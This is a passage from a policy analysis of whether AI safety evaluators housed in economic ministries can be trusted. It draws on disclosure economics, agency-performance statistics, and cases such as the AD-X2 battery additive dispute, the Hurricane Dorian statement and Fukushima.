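In the thousand-model example, the ministry's warnings are no more credible than an honest office's because it chooses which findings to rewrite at random. Suppose that the 130 strongest adverse findings include 115 dangerous models and the 130 weakest include 65. If the ministry publishes only the strongest findings, its warnings are right 88% of the time and deserve more attention than an honest office's. If it suppresses the strongest, perhaps because they concern the country's most valuable company, its warnings are right only half the time. Warnings keep their value only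 if the strongest findings are at least as likely to be published as the weakest.

Some evidence suggests that people discount sources in roughly this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys of about 32,000 people to compare newspaper readers' voting intentions before and after their paper endorsed a candidate in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They estimated that the *New York Times*, which was very likely to endorse the Democrat, moved less than 1% of its readers by endorsing Al Gore, while surprising endorsements, such as the *Denver Post*'s, moved about 3%. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they estimated a paper's leaning from the views of local residents instead of readers. Newspaper readers have also had years to learn which way their paper leans, and few people know an AI evaluator that well.

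A growth ministry may also have a selfish reason to want an evaluator that does not share its views. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, model a policy maker who needs parliament's approval for a project. In a simplified version, the project's benefit lies anywhere between −10 and 10. The minister adds 5 to this benefit when she judges the project, while parliament subtracts 3. An adviser who shares the minister's tastes recommends the project whenever the benefit is above −5. A recommendation then implies an average benefit of 2.5, but parliament needs more than 3, so the minister never gets her project. An adviser who adds only 3 recommends the project when the benefit is above −3. The average is then 3.5, so parliament agrees. The minister loses projects with benefits between −5 and −3, which she would have liked, but gets those above −3.

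### What silence means

A ministry that wants to hide a bad result seldom needs to lie about it, because it can withhold the result just by delaying approval. Falsifying the result is harder, since the ministry needs its scientists to cooperate and has to hope that nobody repeats the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into those where people can lie freely and those where they can withhold evidence but not falsify it. Government testing seems closer to the second kind.

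In theory, it can be hard to gain by withholding information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them, and suggests that the same analysis applies to a regulated firm facing its regulator. If buyers can tell that the salesman is withholding something, they assume the worst, so a salesman whose product is only slightly flawed would rather admit the flaw. Once sellers of slightly flawed products have done so, silence looks worse, and those whose products have somewhat larger flaws admit them too, until everyone discloses everything.

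Suppose that, in the example of the thousand models, the parent department withholds half of the adverse findings and does not replace them with clean reports. The clean reports are still as reliable as an honest office's, and 2.7% of them are about dangerous models. If the public knows that the office tested all 1,000 models, it also knows that the 130 missing reports were adverse. A model with no report then has a 69% chance of being dangerous, the same as a model with a published warning, so the department gains nothing by withholding the findings.

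But suppose that nobody knows which models the office tested, and that it tests only one model in ten. Then 9,130 models have no report. Of these, 9,000 were never tested, and 1,800 of them are dangerous. The other 130 were tested but had their findings withheld, and 90 of them are dangerous. A model without a report therefore has a 20.7% chance of being dangerous, hardly more than the 20% for models in general, so the public will barely notice if the department hides 130 failures.

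Milgrom leaves this second case aside, but it is the natural one for an evaluator that tests unreleased models in private. One model in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) addresses the same problem. A company's managers may have nothing to report, so outsiders cannot treat their silence as an admission. This became a practical problem in 2026, when the American evaluator's reports stopped.

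People may also infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could disclose or withhold private information. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This suggests that a ministry would find it safer to withhold a bad result than to publish false reassurance.

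### Rules that could restore belief

An evaluator could publish a list of its tests, recording each one before anyone knows the result. If a company needs to keep an unreleased model secret, the entry could appear on the day the model goes on sale. In the example, this rule alone means that readers should infer a danger of 69% from a missing report, rather than 20.7%. The rule works even if the ministry remains just as reluctant to publish bad news. The ministry might respond by avoiding tests that it expects to go badly, so the list should also include models that the evaluator asked for and did not get. A company that expects to do well has reason to accept a test, so readers can treat a refusal as some evidence that the company expects to do badly.

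The list does nothing about false clean reports. It also relies on readers being suspicious of gaps, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they will be. Insurers and journalists who follow an evaluator for years may learn to notice gaps, but most chatbot users will not.

A duty to publish by a fixed date helps here because a missing report then plainly breaks the rules. It also prevents harmless delays, which help a ministry with something to hide by making its own delays look harmless too. Suppose that paperwork keeps one clean result in ten from being published. Then 204 reports are missing, 92 of them about dangerous models, and the chance that a missing report is about a dangerous model drops from 69% to 45%.

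If the ministry has a duty to publish but can edit the text, it can meet every deadline with a clean report and bring the danger behind clean reports back up to 12.6%. Selective summaries have a similar effect. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The duty therefore has to cover every test on the list. Some details, such as the steps for making a pathogen, should stay secret, but an evaluator can report that a model failed without explaining how to exploit the failure.

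A right to publish without approval prevents the parent department from editing the text. But testers who depend on the ministry for money and on companies for access may not use this right. If they soften only one adverse finding in ten on their own initiative, the chance of danger despite a clean report is again 5.0%. The right is therefore most useful when a public list and a deadline make it awkward for testers to stay quiet.

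These rules can all work inside a ministry, but a minister who grants a right to publish can withdraw it just before an embarrassing report comes out. A statute would prevent that, and some bills contain publication clauses.

Outside testers would be a further check on a ministry's evaluator. Gentzkow and colleagues find that competition generally reduces distortion, even between news firms with the same bias. A ministry that cleared a model would likewise risk being contradicted if someone else was about to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes third-party evaluators' lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers as an advantage, but notes that they too need access to the models and the developers' permission.

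Even with good rules, the public would take time to believe the findings again. Suppose readers again think it equally likely that a ministry is honest or that it rewrites half of its adverse findings. An honest ministry reports 26% of models as dangerous and a dishonest one reports 13%. If three of the next ten reports are adverse, readers should raise the chance that the ministry is honest from 50% to 72%. If none of the ten is adverse, they should lower it to 17%, although an honest ministry would issue ten reports with no adverse findings about one time in twenty.

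## Statistical comparisons of independent, combined and politically run agencies

In theory, an agency with two missions should do worse than one with a single mission, and officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss or instruct should do better work. Researchers have tested both ideas on large numbers of older agencies, most of which were regulators or ran spending programmes. The researchers usually measured whether an agency met its goals, not whether its findings were true or whether anyone believed them.

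### Regulators with a second mission

In *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017, Carrigan (2012) asked whether the famous failures of agencies with conflicting duties were typical. Of the 144 American federal agencies in the study, 95 did not regulate, 11 only regulated, and 38 combined regulation with other work, such as giving grants. Their performance scores came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used only the component of the grade that rated whether a programme achieved its goals.

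The combined agencies scored an average of 48 out of 100, compared with 63 for the pure regulators and 56 for the agencies that did no regulating. After allowing for each agency's budget and political leaning, Carrigan estimated that combining functions lowered an agency's score by 9.5 points, about a fifth of the average combined agency's score. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17 points. It was almost the same when Carrigan compared agencies only with others in the same department.

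The combined agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, scoring 49 for regulation and 48 for the rest. If officials neglected the mission that is harder to measure, the other mission should have scored well. The results fit better with the theory that having several missions confuses everyone. In a survey of federal staff, 29% of those in combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that this difference explained only part of the gap in performance. Neglect could also fail to show up in the scores, because a programme can set itself an easy safety goal and meet it.

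Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same targets. This counts against housing evaluators in an economic ministry, which may be seeking investment from the company whose model it is testing.

Carrigan also found that agencies that mixed research with other work scored no worse than the rest. Defenders of economic ministries can cite this result, because an AI evaluator looks more like a research programme than a regulator. But the margin of error runs from about 8 points worse to 9 points better, so a penalty nearly as large as the one for regulators remains possible.

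The graders had biases too. They worked for a Republican president, and an agency about as conservative as the Interior Department scored roughly 11 points higher than one about as liberal as the Labor Department. That gap is larger than the one between combined and other agencies. Carrigan adjusts for agencies' politics using experts' ratings, but these cover only departments and large agencies.

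### The selection problem

Governments do not assign missions at random. If they tend to combine missions where the work is already hard, combined agencies will score badly even if combining does no harm.

Suppose there are 100 agencies. Half have easy tasks and score 65, and half have hard tasks and score 45. Combining missions has no effect on any agency's score. If the government combines missions in 32 of the agencies with hard tasks and 8 of those with easy tasks, the combined agencies will average 49 and the other 60 will average 59. A researcher who could not see which tasks were hard would wrongly conclude that combining missions lowers scores by ten points.

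There is some reason to think governments behave this way. Carrigan (2017), in *Clarity or collaboration*, uses a mathematical model to show that one agency can be better than two when the tasks need coordination, despite the damage from mixed goals. Tasks that need a lot of coordination are probably difficult wherever a government puts them.

Selection can also hide part of the penalty for combining tasks. Carrigan notes in the dissertation that governments may break up the combined agencies that perform worst. The survivors would then be unusually good, and the true penalty would be more than 9.5 points. This is a fair point about agencies that have already failed, but it does not cover how governments choose which tasks to combine.

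The same difficulty will affect any comparison of AI evaluators, because a government that puts growth first may both house its evaluator in an economic ministry and give it a small budget for testing.

### A bank supervisor that also sets interest rates

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by studying a single agency as its second mission becomes more or less pressing. This is possible with American banks because each has one of three federal supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Only the Federal Reserve, the central bank, also sets interest rates.

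In *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, Ioannidou (2003) collected 1,013 formal actions that the three supervisors took against troubled banks between 1990 and 1998. These were public, legally binding orders to fix a bank's finances. When the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was one percentage point above its average, the Federal Reserve was about 22% less likely to act against a bank in a given condition. The other two supervisors did not change their behaviour. Ioannidou suggests that the Federal Reserve may have gone easier on banks to offset the pressure from higher rates.

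Economic growth affected all three supervisors in much the same way, so the state of the economy is unlikely to explain the result. A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on one banking crisis, in 1990–93, when 86% of the actions took place and interest rates mostly fell.

This is probably the closest statistical parallel to a ministry responsible for growth that holds an embarrassing AI test result. The supervisors could choose whether to take a step that would publicly hurt a bank. The supervisor that also had another mission took that step less often when its work on that mission was already hurting banks. Outsiders would have struggled to notice this, because nobody publishes a list of the orders a supervisor decides not to issue.

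Ioannidou stops short of concluding that the two jobs should be separate, because combining them may have benefits. Earlier researchers had found that confidential bank ratings helped predict inflation and unemployment. A later study found that the ratings did not improve inflation forecasts and improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points. A ministry might likewise learn something useful for economic policy from its AI tests, but it could ask a separate evaluator for the results.

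The Federal Reserve's enforcement has changed a lot since 2017, even though the agency was not reorganised and kept the same two missions. Its enforcement actions have fallen by more than 58% since Daniel Tarullo, who had led its supervision work, left that year, according to Brookings figures reported by Banking Dive.

### Political appointees and fixed terms

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared the overall PART scores of 614 federal programmes run by either political appointees or career civil servants. Programmes under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower, which Lewis attributed to differences in experience. Programmes scored 4 to 5 points higher if their managers had previously worked in the same bureau, and ten more months in the job added 2 to 2.5 points. A follow-up study of 1,016 programmes, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*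 (Gallo and Lewis 2010), found that programmes run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other managers.

The selection problem arises again here, because appointees may get the harder programmes. They did run larger and more expensive ones, but Lewis adjusted for size and type, and a statistical test found no sign that the remaining differences in who got which programme had distorted the result. The graders' loyalties are less of a worry than in Carrigan's study, because a White House office would be more likely to grade the president's appointees too generously than too harshly.

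Programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the difference between career managers and appointees. Programmes run by commissions scored only 1 to 3 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a secure term matters more than the form of the agency. But only 7% of the programmes in the study had heads with fixed terms, and Congress may grant these terms mainly where the work is easier or has broad support.

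American law has also changed since Lewis collected these scores. The Cato Institute's *The Unaccountability Trap in Government* describes how the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling weakened agency heads' protection from dismissal, while its *Cook* decision left the Federal Reserve's officials protected. A fixed term gives an agency head less independence if the president can end it early, but AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* points out that protection from dismissal is only one part of independence.

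Lewis's data also offer a little support for the idea that political connections protect an office. Programmes led by managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher for clear purpose and sound design, though they were no better run. Such a manager might be good at persuading a sceptical president that an evaluator should exist, but someone else would need to handle the testing.

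### More and less independent regulators

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, studied the authorities that police cartels and mergers in 30 mostly rich countries. They measured independence by legal rules such as the length of the agency head's term and the grounds for dismissal. They measured quality by the star ratings that the trade publication *Global Competition Review* gave the authorities between 2005 and 2014, based largely on a survey of lawyers and economists who deal with them.

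An authority with average independence had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars out of five, compared with just over 40% for one in the top fifth for independence. Stronger legal powers had a similar effect. An AI evaluator without such powers cannot count on that effect.

Well-governed countries may both grant more independence and run better authorities, so Koop and Hanretty adjust for each government's general effectiveness. The pattern still has striking exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lowest scores for legal independence but got five stars, while the Mexican commission created in 2013 had the highest score and got three. An authority may be independent in practice even if few rules guarantee it.

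The study is weaker evidence against ministries than it first appears. Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that were part of a ministry, partly because too few had ratings. Their results therefore show that more independence helps authorities that already have some, but not whether leaving a ministry helps. Koop and Hanretty also found no clear benefit from specialisation, since authorities with other duties did about as well as those that worked only on competition. However, those other duties were things like consumer protection, which conflict with competition policy much less than promoting an industry conflicts with testing it.

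Authorities that had to send politicians more plans, budgets and reports tended to get lower ratings, though this result was significant in only some versions of the analysis. The result is a weak argument against making an AI evaluator publish its findings, because an annual plan for a minister is very different from a test result for the public.

### Which agencies survive

Of 426 American agencies created since 1946, 251 no longer existed by 1997, according to Lewis's count in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. One of them was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology and, like today's AI evaluators, had no power over companies. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer than others. But insulating an agency takes strong political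 support, and that support may be why the agency lasts.

Surviving the first few years is not much reassurance either. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians abolish an agency only after learning what it does, so the risk of abolition does not simply fall as the agency gets older.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied what happened between 1989 and 2012 to Britain's executive agencies, which carry out a ministry's work at some distance from it. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were at no greater risk, while those that depended less on the government's budget had some protection. The agencies that replaced the abolished ones performed no better. We should therefore not expect good work to protect an AI evaluator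 in a ministry from abolition, and media attention may put it at greater risk.

### From large agencies to a small testing office

Government forecasts are closer to an evaluator's work than most of this evidence, because researchers can later check whether they were right. Lewis (2007) summarises several studies of these forecasts. American states' revenue forecasts were most accurate when the forecasting agency mixed political control with job security, with either an appointed head and career staff or a career head and staff without job security. Among federal agencies, agency design made no difference to forecasts for the current year. For some later years, the White House budget office was more optimistic than the less political Social Security Administration, but its optimism did not vary with the number of its political staff.

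Two agencies are a small sample, but it makes sense that bias would appear in forecasts that nobody can check for years. An evaluator that wrongly says a chatbot's safeguards are strong may be embarrassed within days of the launch, when users break them. If it wrongly says that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the error may go unnoticed for a long time. Political pressure is probably more dangerous for findings that take longer to check.

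These studies can help estimate the benefit of separating an evaluator from a growth ministry, but not what the evaluator would lose if companies stopped cooperating, because the agencies studied did not need companies' permission to do their work. Carrigan's figures allow a very rough calculation, if the scores are treated as amounts of useful work. A combined agency scores 48 and would score about 57 on its own. A separate evaluator would then be better as long as lost access reduced its useful work by less than about 17%. Given the uncertainty in Carrigan's estimate alone, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 5% to 26%.

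The findings about managers probably apply best to AI evaluators. A department with thousands of staff can function for a year under a poor director, but in an office of a hundred people the director may personally decide which models to test and which results to publish. The director's experience and a secure term should matter at least as much there as in the programmes Lewis studied.

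## Scientists inside the US Commerce Department: three histories

The US Commerce Department has employed scientists for more than a century, so its history can show what happens when an economic ministry dislikes a finding. The department contains NIST, which houses the AI evaluator, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which forecasts the weather. In 1953 and 2019, the department's leaders turned against their own scientists over something the scientists had published. NIST's investigations of building failures have gone more smoothly, and a separate law has covered them since 2002.

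### The battery additive AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, tested products for other government agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. Tests for regulators took up about 0.05% of the Bureau's budget in 1952, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. The Bureau had no power over companies and normally avoided naming brands.

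A small dispute in 1946 showed how exposed this work was to political pressure. The Bureau's director wrote a letter saying a popular waterproofing paint, Aquella, was no better than its rivals, and more than 20,000 people asked for copies. The governor of Georgia complained to the Commerce Secretary on behalf of people who hoped to distribute the paint, and the Secretary retracted the letter. The Bureau sent out a summary of its test results instead.

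Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 to revive dead car batteries. The Bureau's chemists found that it was a mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates, better known as Glauber's salt and Epsom salts. They had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1950 the Bureau departed from its usual practice and let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against misleading advertising, publish a statement that named AD-X2. In January 1951 it published its own circular against additives of this type. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last.

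Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and the dispute was largely about what their satisfaction proved. A weak battery often recovers if its owner charges it slowly, as the instructions on Ritchie's packets said to do. Only a comparison with untreated batteries could show whether the powder had helped.

Ritchie's distributors wrote to Congress, and 28 senators and a congressman wrote to the Bureau. Allen Astin, its new director, agreed to a test based on a procedure that Ritchie had proposed. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) notes that Astin supervised it personally. His staff added AD-X2 to half of the batteries, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's own experts examined plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated ones from the rest. Ritchie rejected the result, objecting to a change in the rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought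 they had settled the matter, but nobody had put it in writing.

The staff of the Senate's small business committee asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test the powder as well. In December 1952 the staff announced that MIT's results supported Ritchie, though MIT had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. MIT had used acid so dilute that it occurs only in nearly flat batteries, and the Bureau could reproduce just one of the eight effects MIT found, smaller bubbles from treated batteries. But the press had already reported that two of the country's best laboratories disagreed.

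### Astin's dismissal and return

Sinclair Weeks, a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers, became Commerce Secretary in January 1953. He asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 4 March Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. The department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn its copies of the circular, but settled for having them locked away. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that the Secretary wanted his resignation. Directors served at the president's pleasure, but none had been asked to resign before.

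Weeks reasonably complained to the Senate committee that a small firm could not cope with the power of the government if "the Bureau's foot slips". The Bureau was not a regulator and gave the firm no hearing, but a bad report from it could lead the FTC to act against the firm's advertising and the Post Office to stop its mail. An AI company could say much the same about a damaging test today, which is a good argument for letting companies challenge tests before outside experts. Weeks also complained that the Bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place", but sales figures are not evidence about chemistry.

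The protest began on 31 March, when a column by Drew Pearson about the dismissal ran in some 300 newspapers. The American Physical Society warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists into government. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The Bureau also developed weapons, and the head of that work warned that losing people could be catastrophic for the country's guided missile programme.

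Weeks also needed the National Academy of Sciences to carry out a review he had promised of the Bureau's work on AD-X2. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on during the review. Bronk also sat on the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that the Bureau's founding law required to inspect it every year and report to the Secretary. On 17 April, a day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him on for the review. The Visiting Committee then unanimously urged Weeks to keep Astin permanently, and in August he did so.

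In its October report, the Academy's committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and found the evidence sufficient to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was worthless (*Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS*, Physics Today, 1953).

The scientists won only a partial victory. The Bureau's fullest account of its tests, the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it to the public. As far as NIST's historian could establish, nobody ever lifted Sheaffer's ban on the Bureau's publications about additives. The Post Office cancelled a fraud order against Ritchie, and in 1956 the FTC dismissed its complaint against his advertising, after an examiner found that customers' testimony counterbalanced the laboratory tests. Another committee, reviewing the whole Bureau, recommended that the Secretary and the director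 divide responsibility for policy on product tests, so that the Bureau could stay out of politics. The director kept his job, but the Bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products, the work that had caused the dispute. The department's AI evaluator now tests named commercial products again.

### The Hurricane Dorian statement

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian neared the United States, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. Twenty minutes later the Birmingham office of the National Weather Service, part of NOAA, tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet. The office had been getting calls from the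 public about the storm, four of them before he posted it.

Trump kept returning to the subject, and on 4 September he displayed a NOAA forecast map that someone had altered with a marker. The next evening his acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who was in Greece. Mulvaney wrote that it looked as if the weather service had intentionally contradicted the president, who wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". Ross explained that NOAA's forecasts reached the president through National Security Council staff, which apparently did not satisfy Mulvaney. Ross gave the problem to his own chief of staff, Michael Walsh, who began texting NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, at about one in the morning in Washington.

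A few hours later, Jacobs and his communications director, Julie Roberts, met officials at the department's headquarters. David Dewhirst, one of the department's lawyers, typed a statement on his tablet. Jacobs recalled that the first version he saw was unscientific and much harsher, and that he got it toned down. He and Roberts said that they also objected to a sentence criticising the Birmingham office but that the department overruled them. Department officials remembered no objection. Ross approved the text over the phone, and Walsh sent it to Mulvaney. NOAA published it that afternoon with nobody's name on it, because Roberts had refused to sign.

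The disputed sentence said that Birmingham had spoken "in absolute terms" that were inconsistent with the probabilities in the best forecasts. This was narrowly true, because on the morning of the tweet the official map gave a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of winds above 39 miles per hour. But the chance had been falling, and one forecaster said that the office usually issues a watch, its milder form of alert, only when the chance reaches 30–40%. Without falsifying any data, the department used a true but unimportant number to discredit a sound forecast. A ministry could do the same with the results of an AI test.

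The inspector general found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, though he could reasonably infer that his job depended on obeying the White House. Jacobs said that he had considered resigning or refusing, but expected the department to put out something worse without him. Officials who stay to soften an order usually give this defence, and he may have been right. His decision also meant that the public saw NOAA criticising its own forecasters and had no way of knowing that its head disagreed.

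The next day, the weather service's leaders sent all their staff a message defending the forecasts, without waiting for an inquiry or asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later, the service's director praised the Birmingham office at a meeting of meteorologists, who gave its forecasters a standing ovation.

Two inquiries followed. The inspector general, who is part of the department but has her own legal powers, began hers the day after the statement and reported in June 2020. She concluded that the department had led a flawed process and had made NOAA issue a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. She also rejected the department's explanation that it had needed to correct a five-day-old tweet. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), she then accused the department of obstructing publication of the full report, and the department denied it. KSL's *Watchdog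 says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap* describes a joint letter in which a Republican and a Democratic senator told Ross they expected his staff to cooperate with her. The full report was later published.

The other inquiry dealt with NOAA's scientific integrity policy, which forbids political interference with its science. After receiving four complaints, NOAA hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, to examine them. Its panel concluded that the statement was "not based on science" and that senior Commerce officials had largely driven it, according to The Hill's *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*. The panel also found that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the policy (CNN, 2020).

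However, the policy did not necessarily bind the other officials who helped draft the statement, as Anchorage Daily News' *NOAA leaders violated agency’s scientific integrity policy, Sharpiegate investigation finds* (2020) explains. The review therefore blamed two people who said they had objected to the worst sentence, while those who had insisted on it may have broken no rule. NOAA accepted the findings, and Jacobs denied any violation. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that NOAA's acting chief scientist regretted that the panel had recommended no penalty for Jacobs.

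### NIST's investigations of building failures

The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 grew out of frustration with the first study of the World Trade Center's collapse. The engineers who carried it out had no power to demand evidence. They struggled to get blueprints, and scrapyards recycled much of the steel before the engineers could examine it.

The Act lets NIST's director send a team, within 48 hours if practicable, to a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team must include experts from outside NIST. It may enter the site and inspect records, and the director can subpoena evidence and testimony. The team must publish a report within 90 days of finishing its investigation. A separate federal provision bars the use of these reports in lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to lose if its records lead to an unwelcome finding. NIST cannot make anyone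 adopt its recommendations.

Much like an AI evaluator, these investigators work in an economic ministry and have no regulatory powers. But the law gives them access to evidence, so they do not need to keep companies happy to get it. It also requires them to publish. It does not protect NIST's director from dismissal, and the 90 days begin only when the team decides it has finished. NIST started work on the World Trade Center in August 2002 and published its final report on Building 7, the third tower to fall, in November 2008.

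NIST's 2005 report on the twin towers concluded that the aircraft cut columns and knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that the fires then weakened the towers until they collapsed. About 200 experts, more than half of them from outside NIST, worked on the investigation and made 30 recommendations. The report on Building 7 found that ordinary office fires brought it down, mainly because heated floor beams expanded and pushed a girder off its support. This was awkward for the building industry, which had never known a fire to cause the total collapse of such a tall building.

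Some of the findings led to changes in building rules. The International Code Council, a private body whose model code most American states and cities use, added a requirement for an extra stairway in new buildings over 420 feet tall. Property owners objected to the cost and the lost floor space. The council kept the requirement, though owners can install elevators designed for evacuation instead.

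Others were less satisfied. James Quintiere, a fire protection engineer at the University of Maryland, told Congress in 2005 that NIST had not used all its legal authority to gather facts. Campaigners who believe explosives destroyed the buildings have never accepted the findings. In 2009 NIST refused to release some of the data behind its computer model of Building 7, citing a clause in the Act that lets it withhold information that might endanger public safety. The refusal may have been justified, but it prevented outsiders from fully checking the model.

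### What protected the scientists

No law protected Astin or Jacobs from dismissal. Astin kept his job because scientists could refuse to do work his opponents needed. Weeks could not get his review without Bronk, and the government could not easily replace its missile designers. AI testers can also find other jobs easily, so a threat to resign would be credible, but it would put little pressure on a minister who would welcome a smaller testing office.

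Outside reviewers vindicated the scientists both times, but slowly. Astin waited five months for reinstatement and seven for the Academy's verdict on his tests. The Birmingham forecasters waited nine months for the official reports. Delays this long are tolerable if the aim is to clear someone's name, but not if a hospital has to decide this week whether to use a model. The MIT episode also shows that outside testing can add confusion when a politician's staff choose the tester and write the press release. The Academy's committee had more authority, partly because neither Ritchie nor the Bureau had chosen its members.

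Publicity helped fastest in the Dorian case, because anyone in Alabama could see that the hurricane had not come. In the AD-X2 case it helped both sides. When the Better Business Bureau named the product in 1950, *Newsweek* ran a favourable article about it and Ritchie's sales soared. Most readers could not judge a battery test. AI evaluators' findings can be just as hard to check, so they should expect less help from publicity than the forecasters got.

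The building investigators' protections were in place before any dispute began and did not depend on individual courage. To suppress a report, a Commerce Secretary would have to break a legal duty to publish it, and the team's outside members would know what it said. These protections seem a better model for an AI evaluator that stays in the department than a scientific integrity policy that applies only to the scientists.

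### How often this happens

Three cases cannot show how common such pressure is. Two of them are famous because the scientists or their colleagues fought back in public. There would be two scandals if the department had interfered with 20 findings and its scientists had openly resisted one time in ten, or if it had interfered with only two and they had resisted both times. A director who quietly rewrote a report to please a Secretary would probably never appear in a history like this one.

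The building investigations are an imperfect comparison too, because they had both a better law and an easier political position. Victims' families were demanding answers, and no president had publicly committed himself to a theory of why the towers fell. No dispute like those over AD-X2 and Dorian has come to light, but perhaps none would have arisen even without the Act.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether scientists are worse off in economic ministries than elsewhere. AD-X2 fits the critics' argument well, since Weeks had come to office promising a better climate for business and sided with a business against the laboratory. The pressure over Dorian came from the White House and could have reached a weather service in any department. NASA belongs to no ministry, yet its press officers tried to restrict what the climate scientist James Hansen said to reporters in 2005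 and 2006. NIST's dealings with the National Security Agency over encryption raise a different worry, about pressure from a security agency.

A better estimate would need a record of every time a department's leaders asked scientists to change, delay or withdraw a finding, including when the scientists agreed. The Dorian inquiry shows how easily such evidence is lost. Roberts deleted relevant text messages from her government phone, and Dewhirst wrote the statement in a note-taking app and kept no earlier drafts.

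## Safety regulators that were taken out of economic ministries

The Commerce Department kept its laboratories and forecasters after each dispute with them, but governments have moved safety work out of ministries after worse failures. Japan took nuclear safety away from its industry ministry after the Fukushima accident, and Britain took food safety away from its agriculture ministry after mad cow disease. The United States broke up its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Much of the argument against housing AI evaluators in economic ministries relies on these cases and on the 1996 law that ended the American aviation regulator's duty to promote air travel.

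Official inquiries in Japan and the United States blamed conflicting missions. The British inquiry largely rejected that explanation, and the scholar who has studied the American agency most closely rejects it too.

### Nuclear safety in Japan

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promotion and regulation. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, reviewed NISA's decisions but could only give advice.

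In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the ministry that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden damage at its plants. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of this until 2002. Yet when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed Japan's arrangements in 2007, its experts judged that NISA was in effect independent of the ministry's energy office and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

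On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down. Japan's parliament set up its own investigating commission, the first in its history. The commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made.

The commission argued that the regulators had known about the danger and had not acted. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the American nuclear regulator had ordered plants to prepare for a similar loss of power. NISA knew of these measures but did not pass them on. The commission thought these measures might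 have prevented the accident.

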